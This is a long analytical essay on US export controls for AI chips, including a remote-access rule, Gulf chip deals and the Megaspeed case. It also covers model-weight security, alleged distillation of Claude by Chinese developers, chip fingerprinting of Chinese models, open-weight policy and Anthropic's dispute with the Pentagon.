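Export controls traditionally apply when someone ships an item, sends software or discloses technology. BIS, the export-control bureau, had advised that a company selling computing capacity does none of these things, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

These rentals faced some limits. In May 2025 BIS warned chip suppliers that a data centre training models for Chinese companies might be a sign of military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS says an older control already required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia told operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese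 companies. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would leave 49,000 for Chinese customers.

The Biden administration had planned to limit how many chips went abroad. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for exports worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies could still ship chips fairly freely to the close allies in the first tier. Most other countries, including Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, were in the second tier and had national allocations. The third tier contained China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and sales to them remained largely forbidden. By capping the number of chips in Malaysia, the rule would also have capped the number that Chinese companies could rent there.

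In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Two industry sources told Semafor that by July officials were debating whether to replace it (*Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, 2025). BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026.

Some Chinese companies may have bought restricted chips abroad instead of renting them. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell such chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but a May 2025 announcement made it unclear whether they still did. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that they did, according to Greenberg Traurig. One person with knowledge of the supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips might have gone to Chinese firms (Newswav, *US govt plugs gap in advanced chip exports to Chinese entities*). BIS did not require data centres to stop using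 affected chips already running (Quartz, 2026).

### What the rule requires

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total across all the chips involved. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware that such use is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

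Chinese companies cannot avoid the requirement by having a customer from an unrestricted country train a model for them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several buildings either, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. It is less clear whether unrelated Chinese customers count together. WilmerHale describes a total for all the restricted companies at a site, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group.

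The obligation continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts providing this much compute to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator must get a licence even if it had no part in importing them. This greatly extends American authority over hardware that another company already owns in another country.

Suppliers must obtain records of foreign data centres' checks on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If a data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. This gives suppliers a reason to ask, since they would be safer not knowing if the rule depended only on what they knew. But the information still comes from data centres that want the chips, and their customers' owners may be hard to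 trace.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't get one could face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 because this is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments.

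BIS made an exception for recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. This is useful to Chinese retailers and social media companies with customers abroad. The system must do nothing else, so one that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier also has to report the arrangement. Katten points out that the rule's introduction gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence, which contradicts the exemption in the regulation itself.

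The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption benefits American cloud companies, but it also has a security rationale, because US officials can investigate them more easily. These companies still need a licence to rent out more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies.

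WilmerHale describes a control on sending chips to a foreign country or transferring them within one, which would not cover chips that stay in the United States. If so, a Chinese company could still rent chips in a Virginia data centre, although American authorities could inspect the data centre.

### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold of 12,000,000 is therefore about 760 H100s. The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same computing speed. The newer Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the threshold.

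The threshold is low compared with the number of chips used to train frontier models. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s, about 21 times the threshold. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data centre the same year with 100,000 H100s, about 130 times the threshold. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export low-volume orders more than twice that size without a licence.

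The threshold prevents a Chinese company from renting a frontier-sized cluster without a licence, but the company could still train a capable model on 759 H100s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The final training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the same speed per chip, 759 chips would need about 3,700 hours, or five months. This estimate excludes earlier experiments, and by late 2026 V3 was far behind the best models.

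A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would not help much with training one large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly and the sites might then count as linked. It would work much better for running finished models, since each site can serve different users. If no operator knew about the others, BIS would have trouble noticing the arrangement.

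### Treasury's rule, Commerce's name

BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. But BIS issued the 132-page document in the name of its own head, Jeffrey Kessler. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called the way BIS distanced itself from the rule unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*.

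The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American sales abroad, and its secretary, Lutnick, had resisted tighter controls. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted a tougher line. Three days before the rule came out, he complained on television that several departments had spent months asking Commerce to restrict Megaspeed. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Trump described the disagreement as one between not wanting to insult China and going "down and dirty", and declined to say which side was right.

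Bessent's side won the argument over the text, but Commerce runs the licensing system. BIS decides applications case by case, so it could approve many of the arrangements the Treasury wanted to stop. It could also take a long time to decide, because its licensing staff has shrunk.

The legal basis is uncertain too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports and how buyers use exported items. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, and it has written most of the rule as a restriction on hardware. On this view, BIS is controlling how a buyer uses an American chip, which it has long done for weapons programmes. The counterargument is that renting out computing power is a service, as BIS used to say.

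BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit authority over remote access. Mike Lawler, the Republican who introduced it, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not cover remote access. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it has not become law. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, so BIS's support for the bill does not prove that it lacked this authority, though it would still help anyone challenging the rule.

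The 90-day deadline is probably the weakest part of the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition an operator would break by continuing a service it already provides. BIS can at least point to a change in how an operator uses its chips when it starts serving Chinese customers, but when it continues an existing service, only the rule has changed. Challenging the rule would still be difficult, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the usual law on reviewing agency decisions. A foreign operator might also hesitate to sue the agency that decides whether it can buy more chips.

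### The Gulf's bargain

Countries that host data centres have their own aims and bargaining power. The Gulf states can offer cheap energy and large amounts of capital, and they want a domestic AI industry in return. They needed licences for advanced chips even before 2026, so their governments negotiated directly with Washington over how many chips they could have.

G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms, and American officials worried that it might pass technology to China. G42 agreed to remove the Chinese equipment and sell the investments, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and a brother of the president.

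During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the same month that BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary arrangement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain announced that it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

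The licences came more slowly and covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, an advanced Blackwell model. Each allowance is more than a hundred times the threshold in the new remote-access rule. The department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, but did not publish detailed terms. Microsoft said the same month that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, the predecessor to the H100, in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration, and had received permission for 60,400 more.

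American companies were to run most of the chips in the Emirati plan, which keeps the chips within easier reach of US law. This weakens the objection that Washington was giving the technology away, but does not fully answer it, because the buildings and power supply are in another country and G42 would have a large share of the chips. The 2026 rule adds some protection because it applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, so G42 would also need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

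Critics also point to money that went to businesses owned by the families of US officials. In spring 2025 MGX, an Emirati investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, have stakes in World Liberty. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, days before Trump took office in 2025, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

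World Liberty denied that the investment was connected to chips. Trump said he had not known about it and his sons handled such business. The New York Times, which investigated the Binance and chip deals in September 2025, found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The Biden administration had also licensed chips for the Emirates, so there was a case for some sales without any private payment. But G42's chairman was buying into Trump's family business while the company sought permission from Trump's government. This is a serious conflict of interest even if nobody made a bargain, and the unpublished licence terms make it harder to judge whether G42 got unusually good treatment.

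### Megaspeed and Malaysia

Malaysia became important to Chinese companies mainly as a place to rent chips, and Megaspeed's case shows why officials struggle to tell renting from smuggling. Megaspeed, a 2023 spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, became an official Nvidia cloud partner the same year. It bought nearly $5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware in three years, according to New York Times figures in International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*. Nearly $2 billion worth of the chips went into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was generally legal at the time.

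US officials suspect other chips went to China itself. BIS opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the following month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. The New York Times has since reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for eight months after that. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

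Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. In November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An honest count could settle whether chips are missing. Investigators would also need customer records, which the company has not published, to find out who used the remaining chips.

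On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American goods. The department will presume that licence applications for all seven should be denied. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former US security official, argued that the listing would have little effect because it lacked a provision for chips made abroad with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced Nvidia and AMD chips made in Taiwan. The listing came more than two years after the investigation started, so it probably matters more as a warning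 to other buyers than as a restriction on the listed companies.

In a separate case in November, Singapore prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an executive of two companies that bought 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware. They allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were connected with crimes by the seller, Aperia International. Singapore is also investigating whether Megaspeed-linked servers declared as bound for Malaysia went elsewhere.

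Malaysia lets companies import AI chips freely, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export advanced American ones. Its trade ministry is investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported such chips. The ministry said Speedmatrix had never received a permit, according to AWP's *Ermittlungen gegen Tochter von Megaspeed in Malaysia*, so any re-export after the permit rule began would have broken Malaysian law. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in November that there was no evidence any of the chips had left the country.

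According to ServerNews, the Malaysian government says it is not responsible for enforcing other countries' export controls. It has little reason of its own to stop Chinese companies from renting there, because they bring business to its data centres. But Washington can now penalise Malaysia for refusing to help enforce American controls. When BIS decides on licences for Malaysian buyers, it will consider how well Malaysia controls exports and cooperates with American investigators. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

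Better records should make smuggling easier to detect, but the rule may also give Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled chips. A company that could rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia had little reason to pay smugglers' prices for them. If BIS refuses a licence for that arrangement, the company can use domestic chips, rent smaller amounts from several operators, or look for someone to smuggle the hardware into China.

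## Copying, stealing and giving away model weights

A company that cannot get enough chips to train a leading model may still obtain the results of someone else's training by stealing a model's weights, distilling the model or downloading weights that its developer has published. A thief who copies the weights has the entire model and can run it, alter it and remove its safety training, and the developer has no control over that copy. A customer who distils a model, by training another on its answers, acquires only some of its abilities, and the developer can still close the customer's account. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone the entire model. Its only remaining control is the licence, which it can enforce only against users it can identify and sue.

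### Stealing the weights

Training a frontier model takes large amounts of data, expertise and compute, and the weights contain the result. The think tank RAND (2024) pointed out that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. The architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, is easier to steal than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them.

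The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which helps defenders because a large transfer out of a data centre should be noticeable. Few employees need to read the full set. But developers cannot simply store the weights offline, because the machines that answer customers over the internet use them all day. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some developers' staff have also kept weights on their own research hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

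RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted defences into five security levels by the attackers they could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops competent professional hackers who spend modest effort on the target. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand most operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should withstand those agencies even when the weights are their top priority. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the report lists 38 distinct routes of attack. A company has to defend every route, because an attacker needs only one to succeed.

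Developers' public claims are hard to place on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security should stop most non-state attackers, but it excluded the most sophisticated insiders from that claim. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended RAND levels for models with particular abilities, but those recommendations do not show which level its data centres meet today. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had designed its security programme for threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states" (Quinn, *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*). The programme may still fail to stop the attackers it was designed for. Companies have good reason not to publish their defences in detail, but customers and regulators then have to take these claims largely on trust.

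### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

OpenAI made that statement after finding a spy device in its headquarters. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed a criminal complaint against one of the company's engineers, a 35-year-old Saudi national whom the FBI had arrested four days earlier. No court has yet tested the department's allegations, which are described below.

According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September in a San Francisco conference room where executives discussed unpublished research, future products and dealings with the government. Somebody had plugged it into a USB port behind a television and hidden it in toilet paper, probably about two days earlier. PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026), which quotes the department's release at length, reports that its contents were encrypted. The engineer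 was not authorised to enter the room. Prosecutors say security cameras filmed him near it on several dates and, on 5 October, inside it, looking behind the television. The same day, security officers opened an unattended bag and found his identity card beside a second recorder.

In a chatbot account linked to his wife, investigators also found questions about building a continuous audio recorder and encrypting its memory card, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). The complaint does not establish who typed them.

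Prosecutors charged the engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, although the FBI's director, Kash Patel, described protecting such technology as a counterintelligence priority. Investigators have not said whether the recorder captured anything useful, whether anyone received a recording, or whether anyone else directed the plan. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* also mentions a whistleblower who separately claimed, without giving evidence, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic.

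A microphone could pick up a training method, though not terabytes of weights, and the method may be worth almost as much to a rival that already has chips. In a RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to give some insights away. Their main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a complete method. At the highest security levels, that could mean isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work, which would be a heavy burden for a company whose researchers are used to talking to one another.

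### Anthropic's accusations of distillation

Distillation does not require breaking into a developer's systems. Developers routinely distill their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over competitors who distill another developer's models without permission.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

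Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any account Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The developers' requests concentrated on what Claude does best, such as writing code and using software tools. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude write harmless replies to politically sensitive questions and grade answers, which would let DeepSeek use the grades as a training signal. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

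The company says it identified the culprits "with high confidence" from internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests. It traced some accounts to named DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, the timing fitted its public product plans.

If Anthropic describes these matches accurately, they are strong evidence of who was using the accounts. But it published descriptions of its evidence without the underlying data, even though it says in the same post that it is making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the matter. Most of the alleged traffic was about coding, and outsiders cannot check how Anthropic separated distillation from engineers' ordinary requests for help with code. Anthropic says it identified the distillers by the volume and repetition of their prompts, and it gives one approximate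 example. It also had an interest in the conclusion, since it uses the accusations in the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' requests for comment. Others replied that Anthropic was in a poor position to complain because it had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Using false accounts to get around a ban plainly breaches Anthropic's terms. It is much less clear whether training on a model's answers is theft, because the developer still has everything it had before, and an AI model's output may not belong to anyone under copyright law.

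The Decoder reported in the same month that Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, had complained of distillation by Chinese companies. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made the same accusation in a memo to federal agencies. He promised to share intelligence with American developers and to explore ways of holding the distillers accountable. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. The memo itself imposed no penalties, and developers' main defence is still to detect suspicious accounts and close them.

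### How much distillation can copy

Sixteen million exchanges contain far less text than developers use to train a model from scratch. If the average answer were 2,000 tokens long, MiniMax would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 300 million. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Claude's answers could not have replaced the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general knowledge.

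They could have mattered much more in the later stages, where developers use far fewer examples to teach a model to reason, write code or follow instructions. In experiments in 2025, DeepSeek trained a mid-sized open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model, R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it reached only 47%. By this measure, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be ample for teaching particular skills, while DeepSeek's 150,000 would be less than a fifth of the number of examples it used in its experiment.

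That experiment probably shows distillation at its best, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and answers in mathematics are easy to check. American developers usually hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which would explain why, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A 2023 study by Berkeley researchers found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks missing from the imitation data.

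So distillation can transfer a narrow skill almost completely to a model that already has the necessary knowledge, but it is a poor way to acquire that knowledge. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. This may be true of coding, but the published figures are not enough to establish it, especially for DeepSeek. Anthropic also concedes that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, and evidence about those chips appeared in November.

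### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

US officials had been saying for months that Chinese developers were using Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. In February an unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on them in Inner Mongolia and would probably remove the technical traces before release. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* in Outlook India. Neither official published technical evidence.

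Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reports finding traces of NVIDIA's export-controlled Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. His nonprofit group, Unemployment Labs, published the findings on 12 November 2026 in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

The method relies on the random numbers that a developer fills a model with at the start of training. A computer generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. But a chip divides this job among its cores, so the number of cores affects where each number ends up in the model. Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 have 132 cores, Blackwell's B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* explains that training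 changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost as they were. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that reproduced these nearly unchanged numbers.

With so many attempts, some would match by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match should be about 8 sigma above random variation (sigma measures how unusual a result is). The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue also ran the procedure on real chips. A B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, and an H100 could not reproduce them.

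This makes coincidence very unlikely. The main weakness is that the traces identify only the chips on which a developer created the starting numbers. The developer could have done that on a few Blackwells and then trained the model on other chips, though there is no obvious reason to. Specially configured AMD chips could leave a similar pattern. DePue ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the other five models. Those chips would also need an export licence.

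Outside checking of DePue's results is still limited. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed them, but he does not name the researchers, and both companies compete with the developers in question. Soha cites a 14 November analysis that found the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, which did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. The analysis also found that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

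The study does not establish where the chips were or whether anybody broke the law. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that renting Blackwells in Malaysia was generally legal when the companies trained these models. The chips may also have been smuggled. DePue estimates from the size of each model and its training data that the final training runs each used about 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. Even 500 B200s would exceed the limit in the rule of 19 November 2026, so a data centre would now need a licence to host a similar run for a Chinese company.

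Some Chinese developers appear not to have made the switch. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun carry traces of Hopper chips. Epoch AI (2026) studied 1,604 Chinese job advertisements and guessed that developers rarely pre-train large models on Chinese chips.

Researchers have few other ways to find out which chips a model was trained on. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights, found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it analyzed. DePue's method works only because these companies publish their weights, and it might not work for long. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that the method depends on software as well as hardware, so a developer could presumably avoid leaving the same trace by generating its starting numbers differently.

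### Why companies give weights away

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that publishing helps attract talented people. Publishing also helps Chinese developers reach foreign businesses, many of which would hesitate to send their data to a server in China but can run a downloaded model on their own machines. A company short of chips can also gain users this way without running the model for all of them.

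Meta had other motives for publishing its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology, as it had depended on Apple's phones, and that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta would also benefit if outside developers improved Llama or made it cheaper to run. Even so, Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, before releasing the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August.

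Chip makers have the simplest motive, because everyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was paying $6 billion to license technology from the start-up Poolside and hiring more than 100 of its engineers to build an open model. *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who explains the investment as a way to increase demand for chips. Huang presented it as a matter of American leadership, and both explanations can be true.

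Running the largest open models still takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to Latent Space (2026). Even at four bits each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is more than the combined memory of eight H200s, so a user would need at least two servers with eight H200s each. Most people couldn't run K3 on their own hardware, but any medium-sized company or determined government could afford the servers.

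### Who wants limits

The case for limits on publishing weights is that a developer cannot withdraw a published model that turns out to help people make weapons or break into computers, and users can remove its safeguards with a little further training. RAND recommended deciding case by case whether a model's risks justify keeping its weights private. Anthropic goes further, warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and become more dangerous if their developers publish them. Anthropic also sells closed models, which compete with free ones.

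Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can inspect an open model, adapt it and keep using it whatever happens to its developer. DePue's study is an example of such inspection. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration encouraged open-weight models and sought to make American ones the world's standard, so officials in Washington have tended to worry more about the popularity of Chinese models than about openness.

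Two House committees opened an investigation in April 2026 into American companies that build on those models, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. They began with Airbnb, which used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and Anysphere, which based a model for its coding tool Cursor on one of Moonshot's. If Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is right, some of what Cursor's users received may have originally come from Claude. Cisco (2026), which sells security products, argues that the publisher's country is a poor guide to a model's technical origins, and that rules on inherited flaws should be based on the models and data used to build it.

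How much a limit could achieve depends on how quickly open models catch up. Epoch AI put them about four months behind the best closed models in May 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, the only kind it measured. If the lag stays about the same, a developer that withholds a model because of its hacking skills gains a few months before anyone can download a model with similar skills. Defenders can use that time to repair software, but it is too short for most legislatures to pass a law.

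These figures may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can prepare for well-known tests. They also compare only models that outsiders can examine, and closed developers may have stronger ones they have not released. If open models are catching up partly through distillation, better detection of it would lengthen their lag, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Nvidia buys the main host

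On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia had promised to leave the site open. Nvidia has one strong incentive to keep this promise, since more downloads mean more demand for chips.

Nvidia's incentives are worse with rival hardware. Hugging Face also maintains widely used software for running models, and AMD and Huawei need that software to work well on their chips. Nvidia could gain an advantage without blocking anyone by giving its own chips the best support and the earliest updates, and letting the others fall behind. As the owner, it could also use the site's traffic to learn before competitors which models are gaining users.

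The purchase gives Nvidia little power to suppress a model. Hugging Face can delete a file or restrict who downloads it, but it cannot recall copies that people already have. Alibaba also runs a rival site, ModelScope, that hosts many of the same Chinese models. Deletion would still limit the spread of a dangerous model that few people had downloaded, and it would keep a model from users who would not look elsewhere.

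The US government's influence may grow more than Nvidia's. Hugging Face was already an American company subject to American law, but it did not need the government's permission to sell its main product, whereas Nvidia regularly does. If officials informally asked Nvidia to remove Chinese models, it would have to consider its export licences, worth billions of dollars, before refusing. There is no public evidence that officials have made such a request.

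### When governments control weights and companies

The United States briefly had a rule restricting exports of closed model weights. Part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers had published them. It also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open ones, because restricting a model achieves little when people can download one that is just as good. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced this part or the rest of the rule.

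Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have stopped distillation, because a customer who asks Claude questions never receives its weights. To prevent distillation with export law, the government would have to control access to a hosted model, as it tried to do with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

China has intervened at a different point, the sale of a company. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, became known in 2025 for an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and booking travel. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore that year, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and foreign investment. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main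 economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Claude, so Beijing was not protecting the weights of a frontier model. It was presumably more concerned about the engineers and their methods, and about other start-ups that might move to Singapore to sell themselves to Americans. Beijing had leverage over a company based abroad because the founders were Chinese citizens and had developed the technology in China. The order may well deter other founders from moving, but it is less effective at recovering know-how, because Meta's engineers would still know whatever Manus's staff had already explained to them even after Meta returned the shares.

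## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon was running Anthropic's model Claude on systems where Anthropic could neither see how officials used it nor switch it off. Anthropic had supplied it under terms that limited its use. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, Anthropic insisted on keeping two, and the government declared the company a national security risk. Two federal courts have since reviewed that decision on the same facts and reached opposite results.

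### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under looser terms than the public ones. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security objection to them at the time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

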